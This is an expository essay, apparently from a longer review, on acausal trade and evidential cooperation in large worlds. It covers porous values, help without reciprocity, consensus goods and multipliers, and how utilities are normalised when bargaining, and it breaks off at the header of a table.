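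An AI's concern can also spread too widely. Suppose the influence on offer is worth 1,000 units to the aliens and making a cookie uses 1 unit. If a hundred AIs make one cookie each, they have a surplus of 900 units between them, but if a thousand do, they have none. Bostrom suggests limiting the AI's interest to a certain number of the closest alien AIs, which makes it slightly parochial but a better trading partner.

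The AI might also get its cookies without giving anything in return if other agents want the same kind. If every agent waits for the others to trade for the cookies, there will be little trade. One remedy is for the AI to value only cookies that someone made in order to trade with it.

In comments quoted in *Universes can specialize*, Emery Cooper expects "porous and situational values to be a significant part of the picture", measured by value and not by resources. A cookie in every region would use almost no resources, yet it could be most of what some agent wants. Cooper doesn't define "situational", but it may refer to values about how agents handle situations that arise in their regions anyway, such as what they do with defeated enemies. Distant agents could often satisfy these values with few resources too.

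Bostrom's cookie matters only to the AI designed to want it, so the example is little evidence of how common porous values are. Wide concern alone doesn't make a value porous. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible in every region cares about all of them, but each additional happy life uses resources that could have gone to something else.

### Help that nobody returns

The Namuhs may control many galaxies, but they have no motive to help strangers, because no stranger can do anything for them. An agent with wide concerns and no power can't help anyone, but others may still have reason to help it.

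Oesterheld illustrates both positions with a game called the donation ladder. The players form a long list, and each can either give $5 to the next player or keep $2. They all reason alike. The first player can't receive anything, and the last can't help anybody. If nobody knows their place, a player who cooperates should expect the player before her to have done the same. She then gets $5 instead of $2, although the person she helps can never repay her. Cooperating is better even with two players, since a 50% chance of $5 is worth $2.50, which is more than the $2 she could keep.

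If the players learn their places, however, the first player should keep the $2. The second sees that nobody will help her, so she keeps hers too, and each later player does the same for the same reason. Oesterheld proposes that the players should commit to cooperating before they learn their places, or use a decision theory that leads them to act as if they had. This doesn't work for the Namuhs. A player who doesn't know her place still knows that she wants money, so she has a reason to commit. The Namuhs are in the first player's position because of what they want, so they never had anything to gain from committing.

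Other agents can still have reason to cooperate when parochial agents refuse, because an agent in a large universe has many potential helpers. If a fraction p of these helpers are parochial and keep their money, a cooperator can expect $5 × (1 − p), which is more than $2 as long as p is below 60 percent.

Luca has found ways to benefit people in the computable universes that take little effort. These people care about what happens in his world, even though he doesn't care about theirs. Oesterheld thinks Luca should help them, because doing so gives him evidence that agents he may be unable to help are promoting conscious experience elsewhere. Nobody has to check whether the help arrived. *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation* explains that it is enough for an agent to know before choosing that the others reason as it does.

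The same argument gives powerful civilisations a reason to spare weak ones. Suppose a civilisation discovers a primitive neighbour that it could easily destroy for its resources, without risk of retaliation from that neighbour. Because most civilisations hide, none knows whether it is the strongest. If the civilisation spares its neighbour, that is evidence that a stronger civilisation would spare it too.

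According to Oesterheld, only cooperators are worth helping. A cooperator can safely exclude everyone else, because other cooperators who apply the same rule won't exclude her. Stricter rules are risky. If Luca helped only those who could repay him, he should expect agents he can't repay to refuse to help him. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* similarly treats the relevant agents as, to a first approximation, those who also engage in ECL.

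Someone can be a cooperator without believing in other universes. Oesterheld imagines people in a universe with very simple laws who see no reason to think others exist and cooperate only among themselves. He thinks people in more complicated universes should still help them. People who don't know about distant regions can still care about what happens there, whereas the Namuhs know all about other species and don't care about them.

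An agent with no power can't show that it is a cooperator by helping anyone. The last player on the ladder counts as a cooperator because of what she chooses, even though her choice has no effect. A helper would therefore have to work out what a powerless agent would do if it had power, which is much harder than observing what it does.

Oesterheld also says that a compromise would usually weight people's interests by their power, so a cooperating billionaire would count for far more than a cooperating beggar. This seems to conflict with helping the powerless, but the two are compatible if the weight depends on the power that holders of the same values have across all regions, since the beggar's values may have rich supporters elsewhere. Values whose supporters are weak everywhere would then get little weight.

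The case for help without reciprocity also depends on which agents' decisions are correlated. Luca needs his decision to be evidence about agents who can help him, whatever happens to the people he helps. If DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate mostly with those who share their values, Luca's kindness is mainly evidence that other people like him are being kind to strangers, so his values lose something and gain little.

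Parochial owners may still contribute indirectly. If a Namuh-like group has a neighbour with wider concerns, the neighbour can buy some of the group's resources through ordinary trade and use them for acausal trade. This is not possible when a parochial civilisation controls a whole region, because it has no such neighbour.

### What people want for distant others

Researchers have hardly studied how people care about alien civilisations, so Oesterheld looks at how people treat other distant things. Most people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond, but they give fairly little to charity and prefer local causes even when the money would do more good abroad. He concludes that most people are altruistic to some extent but care more about what is near.

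The most detailed evidence he reports is a 2013 study in which Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine how a social change would affect society by 2050. The changes included reducing climate change, legalising marijuana, relaxing abortion laws, and a large increase in the proportion of atheists or Muslims. Participants judged how caring, moral and competent people would be, what values they would hold, how much crime and poverty there would be, and how far society would have developed.

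Their expectations were mixed. For example, they expected a more atheist society to be less friendly but more competent, and legal marijuana to make society worse in both respects. Only their expectations about whether a policy would make people more caring and moral reliably predicted whether they supported it today. Expectations about crime, poverty, technology and the economy mattered in a few contexts at most. Oesterheld cites four other papers, published between 2012 and 2015, with similar findings in other policy areas.

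If people also want alien societies to have kinder citizens, a distant civilisation could satisfy that preference by raising them. But the study didn't ask participants to judge the overall welfare of the future societies, so they may have treated kindness as a sign of welfare. People also disagree about what it means to be moral, as a devout Jain and a devout Salafist would. In addition, the participants were judging the future of societies like their own, where their grandchildren might live. They could care about that future and still be completely indifferent to strangers in another galaxy. Oesterheld treats the findings as an illustration until others replicate them.

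He also cites Napier and Luguri, who found that people who were thinking abstractly gave less weight to loyalty, authority and purity, the values most often tied to a particular group. This suggests that people's far values are less parochial than their near ones. But far values may also be weaker. Sarkissian and colleagues (2011), whom he also cites, found that people are more relativist when they judge the acts of extraterrestrials or members of other cultures.

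Philosophers' views about ethics are better documented. In a survey Bourget and Chalmers published in 2014, 23.6 percent of philosophers described themselves as consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Another 44.1 percent chose deontology, which centres on duties, or virtue ethics, which centres on character, and 32.3 percent gave some other answer. But 68.2 percent would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and only 7.6 percent would not. Most philosophers who reject consequentialism therefore probably still care about results, so the 23.6 percent figure understates how many could benefit from acausal trade. The survey included no question about whether they care about results in other universes.

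The values of people who would actually cooperate matter most for trade, but there is little evidence about them. In the philosophers' survey, answers to Newcomb's problem were only weakly related to other views. The strongest correlation Oesterheld lists is about 0.15, and the link with answers to the trolley problem was too weak for him to report. Among LessWrong users surveyed in 2012 and 2013, the answer to Newcomb's problem that favours acausal cooperation was about ten times as popular as the other. Many of these users were consequentialists, very few were conservatives, and they cared more about animals than the average Westerner.

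But these people found the idea early, and early adopters are often unusual. Oesterheld compares them to computer users in 1970, who were very different from today's users. Consequentialists may also be quicker to notice an argument about distant results, in which case their numbers on LessWrong partly reflect who was likely to hear of the idea.

All of this evidence comes from one species, and largely from one period of its history. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* argues that humans would need to find out what values their distant counterparts hold, and in what proportions, before acausal cooperation could change what humans do. Surveys on Earth can't measure those proportions. Oesterheld gives an evolutionary reason to think that aliens also have separate near and far values, since any species that builds a civilisation must be able to both plan for distant events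 and deal with its immediate surroundings. He also thinks that most cooperators might be AI systems, to which this reasoning needn't apply. As Bostrom's cookie shows, their designers could give them far values that no evolved species would have.

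## Goods that many value systems share

In the trades described so far, agents make what someone else wants or build a compromise between their favourites. They can instead all make a consensus good, which each of them values a little but none ranks first.

### Universal concerns

Oesterheld imagines people who share a few concerns, such as justice, welfare and freedom, but also have many they don't share, such as their own comfort and the success of their own tribe. He argues that they can produce gains from trade by moving resources from private concerns to shared ones.

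Suppose a hundred people each put 90 percent of their weight on a private concern and 10 percent on justice. Acting alone, each would work on their private concern, which matters nine times as much to them. If they instead maximise an equally weighted sum of their utility functions, the private concerns together still have 90 percent of the weight, but each has only 0.9 percent, while justice has 10 percent. One project can rarely serve many private concerns at once, so by the group's measure, a given amount of effort usually does about eleven times as much good when it goes to justice as when it goes to a private concern.

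Some concerns are more widely shared than others. Oesterheld guesses that more agents in the multiverse value eternal flames than value any typical religion, and that still more value justice. Forethought describes a range from copies of oneself, to societies with one's own nationality, culture or ideology, to societies of human-like minds, to whatever a widely accepted ethical system ranks highest. At any point in this range, people can gain from moving resources towards the more widely valued end.

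A compromise utility function might not give a popular value any positive weight if the value has as many opponents as supporters. Oesterheld's examples are Marxism, Islam and the United States, which many people like and many others dislike.

### A million galaxies

Forethought gives an example with much larger numbers. A million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with either simulated copies of themselves or something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each owner values their own copies a thousand times as much as the same amount of the consensus good, and barely values other people's copies. The value of both goods grows in proportion to the resources spent on them.

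Without trade, each owner fills one galaxy with copies of themselves and values it at 1. If all the owners switch to the consensus good, each of them values all million galaxies at 0.001 each, for a total of 1,000. Every owner is then a thousand times better off by their own measure, even though none of them makes any copies.

The value after the switch is n × v, where n is the number of owners and v is the value of the consensus good relative to an owner's favourite. This is the formula for hybrid goods with v in place of s, so a consensus good is mathematically equivalent to a hybrid good with a very low s. But v, unlike s, need not fall as more owners join, because the good needs no changes to suit owners who already value it. If v is 0.001, a thousand owners would break even and ten thousand would gain tenfold.

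Suppose one more owner joins who values only the consensus good. This owner fills their galaxy with it whatever the others do. When the other million owners switch to it, the amount rises from one galaxy's worth to 1,000,001, so this owner gains about a millionfold without doing anything differently.

The gain would be much smaller if this owner also saw some value in the copies. If the consensus good is happiness, for instance, and the copies are fairly happy, a galaxy of copies might be worth a tenth as much to this owner as a galaxy designed for happiness. The owner would then start with a value of about 100,001 instead of 1, and the switch would bring only a tenfold gain.

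Owners who value the consensus good less than a millionth as much as their own copies would lose by switching to it, even if everyone else's switch depends on theirs. Oesterheld likewise says that moving resources to universal concerns is bad for agents who care only about their private concerns.

### Why nobody pays alone

An owner who switches alone gives up a galaxy worth 1 for one worth 0.001, so each owner is tempted to leave the switching to others, as with hybrid goods. Economists call this the free-rider problem. It arises with public goods, such as clean air, because people can benefit from them without paying.

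Forethought calls the consensus good a moral public good because people want it to exist for moral reasons, even if they never use it. The term comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, but Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might be willing to help relieve poverty, but only if they were assured that everyone else would too.

In *Moral public goods*, Christiano imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about themselves about as much as about all the peasants combined. Each person's welfare is logarithmic in income, so a coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves, so a noble who gives away a coin values the peasant's gain at only a hundredth of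 their own loss. If all thousand nobles give a coin, the peasants gain a thousand times as much, which each noble values at ten times their own loss. With these numbers, a noble would most like all the nobles to give up 45 percent of their income, which would raise the peasants' income to five and a half times its former level.

One reader of Christiano's post doubted that donors care what their giving achieves. The reader argued that if they did, there would be more attempts to coordinate foreign aid, so people probably give to see themselves as good. The reader later admitted to having overlooked the World Bank and the target for rich countries to give 0.7 percent of their income. The objection still matters for acausal trade, because a person who wants only to feel generous gains nothing when a distant civilisation ends poverty.

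Owners who can communicate might sign a contract that takes effect only if enough people sign. Forethought modelled a contract that needs 90 percent of 100 million people to sign, where each person values the consensus good 0.001 percent as much as their favourite. If it takes effect, each signer pays $1 and gets a benefit worth $900 to them. Yet it has only about a 0.001 percent chance of taking effect, because each person can get the same benefit without paying if enough others sign. Requiring everyone to sign would remove the incentive to free-ride, but a single holdout could then block the deal. People might also change their values to stop caring about the good, so that nobody would ask them to pay. Forethought concludes that taxation is currently the best solution, but no government can tax regions it can't reach.

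### Basic goods, copies and the consensus good

The person described earlier, who spends $400 on basic goods and the rest on copies of themselves, comes from a fuller model in Forethought's article. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + 5 × 10⁻¹² g,

where x is spending on their own basic goods, y is spending on copies of themselves, and g is everyone's total spending on the consensus good. There are 10 billion people and $100 trillion to spend, and a unit of any good costs $1.

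An extra dollar spent on basic goods adds 1/(2√x) to utility, which falls to 0.025, the value of a dollar's worth of copies, when x reaches 400. Without coordination, a dollar spent on the consensus good adds only 5 × 10⁻¹², so nobody buys any, whether one dictator owns everything or everyone has an equal $10,000.

If people coordinate so that all 10 billion spend a dollar on the consensus good whenever one of them does, spending a dollar adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to each person's utility. This is twice the value of a dollar's worth of copies, so people stop making copies. They now buy basic goods only until the marginal value falls to 0.05, which happens at $100 per person.

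| Who decides | Basic goods | Copies | Consensus good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | 0 |
| 10 billion people, uncoordinated | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | 0 |
| 10 billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | 0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination changes spending far more than it raises utility. An uncoordinated person has a utility of √400 + 0.025 × 9,600 = 260. A coordinated person has √100 + 5 × 10⁻¹² × 99 × 10¹² = 505, slightly less than twice as much, but everyone on the planet stops spending on their private aims. For an additional person with $10,000 who valued only the consensus good, spending on that good would rise from $10,000 to $99 trillion, almost ten billion times as much.

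The result also depends on the size of the group. Each person values copies 5 billion times as much as the consensus good, so a group of 4 billion wouldn't fund the consensus good at all. Forethought is very unsure what the actual ratio would be, but considers a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible.

If returns to both goods diminish smoothly, people shift spending between them gradually. Suppose a hundred people each have a utility of √x + 0.1√g, where x is now all their private spending. A dictator with everyone's money would spend about 1 percent of it on the consensus good. If the hundred divide the money equally but don't coordinate, they spend only about 0.01 percent of it on that good, because each is poorer than the dictator and has more pressing private wants. If they coordinate, they spend half of the money on the consensus good.

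### The multiplier in a large world

Agents in separate regions can't sign contracts, but Forethought thinks evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) could be a very strong way to fund consensus goods. An agent that spends a dollar on copies of itself should expect similar agents elsewhere to spend on copies of themselves, but it values only what its exact copies make. If it spends the dollar on a consensus good instead, it should expect similar agents to do the same, and it values what all of them make.

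The return on switching therefore depends on a multiplier:

M = correlated agents who share the consensus good / correlated agents who share the idiosyncratic good.

Switching is worthwhile if M × v is greater than 1. In the million-galaxy example, M is a million if all the owners decide alike, because each owner is the only one who wants their own copies.

An agent can no longer free-ride, for the same reason that a player in the donation game can't get $43 when all the other players are its exact copies. It also can't avoid contributing by changing its own values, because it should then expect the others to change theirs too.

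Even a weak correlation between owners' choices can make switching worthwhile. In the million-galaxy example, an owner loses 0.999 by switching and gains 0.001 for each additional owner who switches. Switching is therefore worthwhile if it leads the owner to expect more than 999 additional switchers among the other 999,999, or about one in a thousand. If it raises the probability that each other owner switches by one percentage point, the owner can expect about 10,000 more switchers, who together add about 10.

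Agents with uncorrelated decisions can still benefit from a consensus good without contributing to it. Oesterheld advises cooperators to help only other cooperators, but they can't follow this advice when they produce a consensus good, because it benefits anyone anywhere who cares about it.

Concentrated power on Earth also matters less under ECL. The dictator in the table bought none of the consensus good because nobody else's spending depended on theirs. With a multiplier of 10 billion from agents elsewhere, the same dictator would spend $100 on basic goods and nearly $100 trillion on the consensus good. Forethought suggests that the multiplier could exceed 10³⁰. The utility function stops making sense at that scale, because the dictator would spend about 10⁻³⁸ dollars on food and shelter.

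Forethought expects a large multiplier because private aims can vary enormously. The number of possible human genomes is astronomical, and two people with the same genome can still want different things because they have led different lives. An aim that refers to the agent itself, such as its own consumption, has no other supporters. For such aims, M grows with the size of the universe. If distant agents can share the aim, a larger universe contains more supporters of both the aim and the consensus good, so M may stay the same.

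The simple ratio counts all correlated agents equally, but an agent should give more weight to those whose decisions correlate more strongly with its own. Suppose that for each agent with a particular private aim, a million others share only the consensus good, and that all of them value it a thousandth as much as their private aims. If the correlation is equally strong with everyone, M is about a million, and switching to the consensus good gains a thousand times as much value as it gives up. If the correlation is perfect between agents with the same private aim but only 1 percent as strong with the rest, M falls to about 10,000, and switching gains ten times as much as it gives up. At 0.01 percent, M is about 100, and agents should keep serving their private aims.

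The article gives conflicting views on the size of M, which depend on how closely an agent's private aims are linked to the way it makes decisions. DiGiovanni's doubt about correlation between agents with different values is also a reason to think M is smaller, but it may be less serious for consensus goods than for other trades, because the partners already share some values. If two agents decide alike because they have the same history, they probably have the same private aims too, and M could be close to 1, but if they independently reached the same theory of rational choice, their private aims could be almost anything.

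### People who protect their private aims

A high multiplier makes the consensus good cheaper, but some people wouldn't buy more of it. Someone who always spends a tenth of their budget on the consensus good might have the utility function

u = x^0.9 × g^0.1.

Suppose a person's utility is x^0.9 × g^0.1, where g is the money they spend on a consensus good and x is the money they spend on everything else. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. If cooperation turns each dollar spent on the consensus good into M dollars, the person's utility becomes M^0.1 × x^0.9 × g^0.1. The factor M^0.1 is the same however they divide their money, so they still spend a tenth of it on the consensus good, even if M is 10³⁰.

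Forethought derives this pattern by modeling a person's choices as a bargain between their private and consensus goals. If the two sides have equal influence and the same kind of returns, the Nash bargaining solution always divides the budget in the same proportions. If the consensus side has linear returns and the private side has logarithmic ones, the consensus good gets a larger share as the person becomes richer, but the multiplier still doesn't affect that share.

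In this derivation, g is only what the person spends on the consensus good, not the total that everyone spends. The person therefore values their own contribution, which Forethought says is a kind of idiosyncratic good. They would gain nothing if others filled a million galaxies with the consensus good. Today's donors are dividing ordinary incomes, so their habits may be weak evidence of what people would do with galaxies they will never visit.

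Oesterheld raises a related problem with his own argument, which assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of private and universal concerns. People may protect their private concerns in other ways. He suggests that most people care almost exclusively about their own well-being until it reaches some threshold. The square root in Forethought's model gives basic goods some similar protection. Coordination cuts spending on them from $400 to $100 per person but doesn't eliminate it.

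If people value private spending up to a strict threshold and the multiplier from coordination is too low, they will spend up to that threshold before funding a consensus good. Suppose that a thousand people share 5,000 units of resources. Each values private spending at 1 per unit up to one unit, and the consensus good at 0.0005 per unit. If all thousand coordinate and give up one unit each, the resulting 1,000 units of the consensus good are worth only 0.5 to each person. They therefore spend 1,000 units on themselves first and the remaining 4,000 on the consensus good. A dictator with the same values would spend one unit privately and 4,999 on the consensus good. A civilisation with a single ruler could then have more to offer distant agents than one that shares power widely.

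### Smaller groups with more in common

People can also coordinate on a good that only some of them share. Forethought considers a nationalist who values a unit of resources at 1 if it goes to copies of themselves, 0.01 if it benefits their nation, and 0.0001 if it goes to the good that everyone values. Of 10 billion people, 1 billion are nationalists from the same nation. If those nationalists coordinate on benefiting their nation, the return is 1 billion × 0.01 = 10 million. If all 10 billion people coordinate on the universal good, the return is 10 billion × 0.0001 = 1 million, so the nationalist does ten times better in the smaller group.

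In general, a group of S people who value their shared good at v_S does better by itself than as part of a group of L people who value a wider good at v_L if

S × v_S > L × v_L.

If the world consisted of ten such nations with a billion nationalists each, they would all choose their own nation and nobody would fund the universal good. Someone who valued only the universal good would then gain nothing from this cooperation.

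The result can also depend on which groups can coordinate. *Moral public goods* considers people in rich countries who care equally about themselves, their country and the world. If each country sets its own policy, it might spend 10 percent of its redistribution abroad, although everyone would prefer a joint commitment to spend 50 percent.

A large universe changes the comparison for the nationalist, who values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as the universal good. If the nation exists in only one region, nobody elsewhere wants to benefit it. The universal good is the better choice once its correlated supporters outnumber the nationalists by more than a hundred to one, which seems easy if it has supporters in many regions. An ideology that civilisations tend to invent independently would be a stronger competitor than the nation, because it would also have supporters throughout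 the universe.

### What people would agree on

People gain from coordinating on a consensus good when they share some aims but put most of their resources into others. They would have no reason to trade if they agreed fully, and no such good to coordinate on if they disagreed completely. Any subgroup with a shared aim can cooperate without waiting for the rest.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that today's agreement about health, wealth and autonomy is only weak evidence that people already have enough in common, because these goods are useful for so many different purposes. For example, someone who wants pleasure and someone who wants people to get what they prefer would both fund a hospital, but they might disagree completely about how to fill a galaxy where nobody was ill.

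Oesterheld is reasonably confident that many agents in distant civilisations want to satisfy the preferences of at least some others, such as innocent agents who can return favours. He bases this on research into how cooperation evolves. It is less certain that fairness is widely shared. A progressive may think large differences in wealth are unfair, while a libertarian may object to the taxes that reduce them as unfair. But most people recognise many other kinds of unfairness, so the two still have some common ground.

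People who value preserving cultural traditions care about them wherever they exist, even though each tradition is a private concern of the people who practice it. This value is usually weak, and people tend to abandon it when it conflicts with something else. Oesterheld notes that few people would want human sacrifice to continue for the sake of tradition.

Moral reflection might also have wide support, since he thinks more agents want carefully considered values put into practice than unconsidered ones. But some of them may support reflection only because they expect it to prove them right. They can't all be right, so this support could shrink as they reflect.

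What people agree on may matter more than how strongly they care about it. In the million-galaxy example, owners put everything into the consensus good whether they value it half as much as their own copies or a thousandth as much. Forethought therefore suggests that a society of fairly selfish people might fund the same things as a society of altruists. An outsider might still consider those things bad. Forethought's examples include excessive punishment of wrongdoers and vast nature preserves, which it counts as worthless. It would rather people spent the resources on themselves, which it considers weakly good.

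Forethought doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. But an outsider can lose a lot without direct opposition. Suppose the million owners agree to switch their galaxies from happy copies to empty nature preserves, and one additional owner cares only about happiness. If this owner values each galaxy of other people's happy copies at 0.1, the million galaxies were worth 100,000 to them before the switch. Afterwards, only their own galaxy has any value to them.

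The range of agents who cooperate also affects what they choose. If only humans cooperate, they may fill space with happy humans even if other kinds of minds could experience more joy from the same resources. ECL could include aliens with very different biologies, so the agents might choose something with broader appeal. But civilisations that practise ECL may resemble each other. Forethought suggests they might all come to value survival, growth and knowledge because these are useful, even if they aren't good in themselves.

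Oesterheld warns that acausal cooperation weakens people's reasons for trying to change what others care about. Suppose someone cares about suffering more than most cooperators do, but lives in a civilisation where concern about it is average. They could try to make their neighbours care more about suffering and less about nature. But this would be evidence that agents who care less than average about suffering are pushing their own civilisations the other way, which would offset the effect. Trying to change a civilisation's values makes more sense if those values are far from the average among cooperators, because cooperators everywhere could then benefit from moving them towards it.

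## Whether scope-sensitive aggregative values gain most

Someone with scope-sensitive aggregative values adds up what is good wherever it occurs and cares in proportion to the amount. They can therefore benefit from work done in any region, and they always have a use for more of it. This is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to think that such values gain most from acausal trade, while parochial or satiable values have little to offer or receive.

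The claim that scope-sensitive aggregative values gain most is an inference from several published remarks, and it doesn't seem to have been defended in detail. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of answers to common objections, Nguyen and Aldred point out that nobody can help a distant partner who wants to eat ice cream himself. The Center on Long-Term Risk's commentary suggests that simple views such as utilitarianism are also easier for strangers to understand and serve.

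Suppose a thousand distant regions each have 10 units of resources to spare. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible can benefit from all 10,000 units. Someone who wants a one-unit nature reserve in every region can benefit from 1,000, and someone who cares only about their own region can't benefit from any.

The argument is about the form of a value, not its moral merit. Nguyen and Aldred imagine agents who want lots of green triangles in our part of the universe because they find them funny. If these agents instead want as many triangles as possible everywhere, they are as well placed to gain from acausal trade as a utilitarian.

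### Four meanings of "gain most"

"Gaining most" could mean having the largest gain in utility, the largest gain relative to what a value had before, the largest share of the surplus, or the most reason for the value's holders to change what they do. These measures can give different rankings even when only two people trade. In Treutlein's example of Alice and Bob, Alice has 10 units of resources and linear returns, while Bob has 5 units and returns that diminish within each region. The table compares their results under the Nash bargaining solution.

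| Measure | Alice (linear) | Bob (diminishing) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility without and with trade | 10 → 11.3 | 3.16 → 3.84 |
| Amount gained | 1.3 | 0.68 |
| Increase over the baseline | 13% | 22% |
| Share of the largest gain possible without harming the other | 52% | 52% |
| Share of own resources spent on the other's goals | 18% | 63% |

Alice comes first only in the amount gained, and that comparison is meaningless because the scale of each utility function is arbitrary.

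The percentages depend on where zero is set, but not on the scale of the utilities. Here, zero is the utility of a universe that contains nothing the agent values. Adding 100 to all of Bob's utilities would cut his increase from 22 percent to less than 1 percent without changing any of his choices.

Each person's gain can be measured as a share of the most they could gain without making the other worse off than before. This share doesn't depend on the choice of scale or zero point for either person's utility. Alice could gain at most 2.5 and Bob at most 1.31, and each gets about half of their own maximum.

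Measuring gains in resources also avoids the problem. Nguyen and Aldred report that Oesterheld, in conversation, estimated that acting on ECL is about as good for his values as multiplying the resources of agents who share them by 1.5 to 5. On this measure, Alice's gain is worth 13 percent more resources and Bob's is worth 48 percent more, because he would have to spend about 7.4 units at home to do as well without her. For S, the reserve lover from the earlier example, no multiplier is large enough to match the gain from trade, because no amount of extra resources at home would put a reserve in someone else's region.

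How much people gain from a trade is separate from how much it changes what they do. The owner who valued only the consensus good gained about a millionfold when a million others switched to it, but did nothing differently. Bob gains modestly but redirects most of his resources. Nguyen and Aldred also cite researcher Lukas Finnveden's estimate that ECL strengthens, by a factor of 1.5 to 10, the case for working on AI systems that benefit other value systems. This is an estimate of how much priorities should change, not of which values would gain most.

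### Putting utilities on one scale

A compromise that maximises a sum of utilities has to give each utility function a scale, and the choice of scale can determine who benefits. In Oesterheld's cake game, player 2 values a strawberry cake at 4 and a vanilla cake at 1. We could equally well write these values as 400 and 100. The plain sum would then be largest if player 2 got every cake.

A common solution is range normalisation, which scores each agent's worst possible outcome at 0 and the best at 1. Suppose the world contains a million units of resources. L wants as many units as possible spent on computers, and S wants one unit spent on a monument. Building the monument raises S's score by 1 and lowers L's by only 0.000001, so anyone maximising the sum of the scores will build it and spend the other 999,999 units on computers.

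S is therefore always fully satisfied, which takes away a millionth of L's possible total. Whether L gains depends on who owned the resources. If S owned half of them and would have left everything beyond the monument unused, L's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.999999. But if S owned nothing, L would have had a utility of 1 without a compromise and loses a millionth by joining. Half a million agents like S, each owning nothing and wanting a different monument, would take half the world from L and give nothing in return.

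Oesterheld makes the same objection with a millionaire and a beggar. If a compromise gives their preferences equal weight, the millionaire spends half her resources on the beggar's wishes and gets little back, so she has no reason to accept it.

Range normalisation can be unfair even to agents with equal resources. In another of Oesterheld's examples, one agent cares above all about a state of the world that is very rarely attainable. The other classes every state as either good or bad, and most decisions affect the probability of a good one. On a scale from 0 to 1, ordinary decisions barely change the first agent's score, so the compromise nearly always favours the second. Scope-sensitive values can put their holder in the first agent's position. If the best possible outcome is a universe full of happy people, saving a thousand lives is worth almost nothing on this scale. Oesterheld suggests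 giving such values extra attention when a rare opportunity to serve them arises, since their holders would otherwise have little reason to cooperate.

If an agent's utility has no upper limit, range normalisation isn't possible, because there is no best outcome to set at 1. This is a problem for anyone who values each additional happy life as much as the last and doesn't know of any limit on how many there can be.

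Variance normalisation instead scales utilities so that each varies equally across the possible outcomes. Oesterheld considers this promising because Owen Cotton-Barratt has shown that, under certain assumptions, only this method gives all parties the same voting power. But someone has to choose how likely each outcome is, and the scaling depends on that choice. If every division of the million units between L and S is equally likely, S almost always gets the monument, so S's utility hardly varies. It is then scaled up so much that the monument counts the same as 290 million units spent on computers, far more than the million that exist. If S has an even chance of getting the monument and L's total is as uncertain as before, the monument counts for about 580,000 units.

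Equal voting power also doesn't guarantee that everybody gains, as in Treutlein's example, where a player loses under variance normalisation. Someone who already knows that a method favours their values has a selfish reason to choose it. Oesterheld points out that their choice is then poor evidence that people the method disadvantages will also accept it.

### Equal gains

Oesterheld proposes choosing the weights so that everyone expects the same gain from the compromise. This would rule out the millionaire's loss, but it would still require a scale for comparing gains.

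In the earlier reserve example, suppose that owners like S control a tenth of all regions. Without trade, a tenth of the 100-unit regions have a reserve, and L's good gets 90 units per region on average. Let a reserve in every region count as 1 for S, and 100 units per region count as 1 for L. If a fraction r of the regions have reserves, the gains are

S: r − 0.1

L: 0.1 − r/100.

The gains are equal when r is about 0.2, so four fifths of the regions would have no reserve, even though building the rest would take less than one unit per region from L. If S's utilities instead count for a tenth as much, the gains are equal when every region has a reserve. The same rule then gives S five times as many reserves.

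Oesterheld acknowledges that the condition involves comparing utilities between agents. He thinks a mistake in this comparison does less harm than in a plain sum because everybody still gains something, as both sides do in this example. The Nash bargaining solution avoids the comparison. Dividing S's utilities by ten also divides the product of the two gains by ten at every possible outcome, so the same outcome still has the largest product. On either scale, this rule puts a reserve in every region.

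That is the obvious outcome to choose, since reserves require so few resources. It contradicts the claim that linear values gain most relative to what they had before, because S gets ten times what it had and L gets only a tenth more.

Oesterheld suggests that, instead of using the no-trade baseline, one could measure what each party adds by comparing the full compromise with one that leaves that party out. This would give very different results for two satiable owners if one brought a region full of unused resources and the other brought nothing.

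### Choosing weights in advance

An agent that would lose from a compromise today might have agreed to it before learning what it owned. Oesterheld calls weights chosen this way updateless, meaning agents keep to the policy that looked best beforehand even after they learn more. In his cake-maker game, committing to the plain sum gave each agent an expected utility of 2.2, but the agent who preferred strawberry got nothing if the machine made vanilla.

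Once the agents know the machine makes vanilla, a more natural compromise gives double weight to the one who prefers strawberry. Each agent then presses the button that sends 20 percent more cake to the other, and both are 20 percent better off than if they had sent the cake to themselves. But if they expect to choose the weights this way whichever flavour the machine makes, each has an expected utility of only 1.8 instead of 2.2.

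The same argument can give L a reason to accept range normalisation. Suppose that L and S each have an even chance of owning all million units, and will find out tomorrow which of them does. If each serves only itself, both have an expected utility of 0.5. If they commit to maximising the sum of their utilities, L gets 0.999999 and S gets 1, whoever turns out to own the units. L should therefore commit today, although it will lose a millionth of its utility if it turns out to own everything.

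However, these agents already know what they value and are only uncertain about their circumstances. The economist John Harsanyi went further and asked what people would choose if they didn't know which person they would be. Oesterheld thinks it seems reasonable to give every utility function equal weight from that position, though this leaves open how to scale them. Treutlein objects that even updateless agents have some beliefs about whether a deal will benefit them, and will refuse if they expect to lose. For example, an L that has always expected to own nearly everything has no reason to act as if it didn't expect this.

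Learning more can remove an agent's reason to cooperate, so Oesterheld suggests persuading agents to become updateless before they encounter information that would greatly change the weights. A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* doubts that early commitments work so well. An agent's later decision whether to make a particular sacrifice may be evidence about others who face a similar choice then, but not about those who are now deciding whether to commit. If so, an agent who intends today to cooperate later may gain less help from others than it expects.

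### Uncertainty about other agents

Agents must also estimate how common other values are, and their own values may bias the estimate. If an agent treats its own existence as evidence that agents like it are common, it will expect fewer trading partners with different values. Treutlein studies this with two types of agent that have equal resources and divide the gains according to the Nash bargaining solution. The table shows the percentage increase in each type's utility according to his formulas. The linear column follows from the same set-up.

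| Probability that another agent shares one's own type | Linear returns | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, a billion units of resources |
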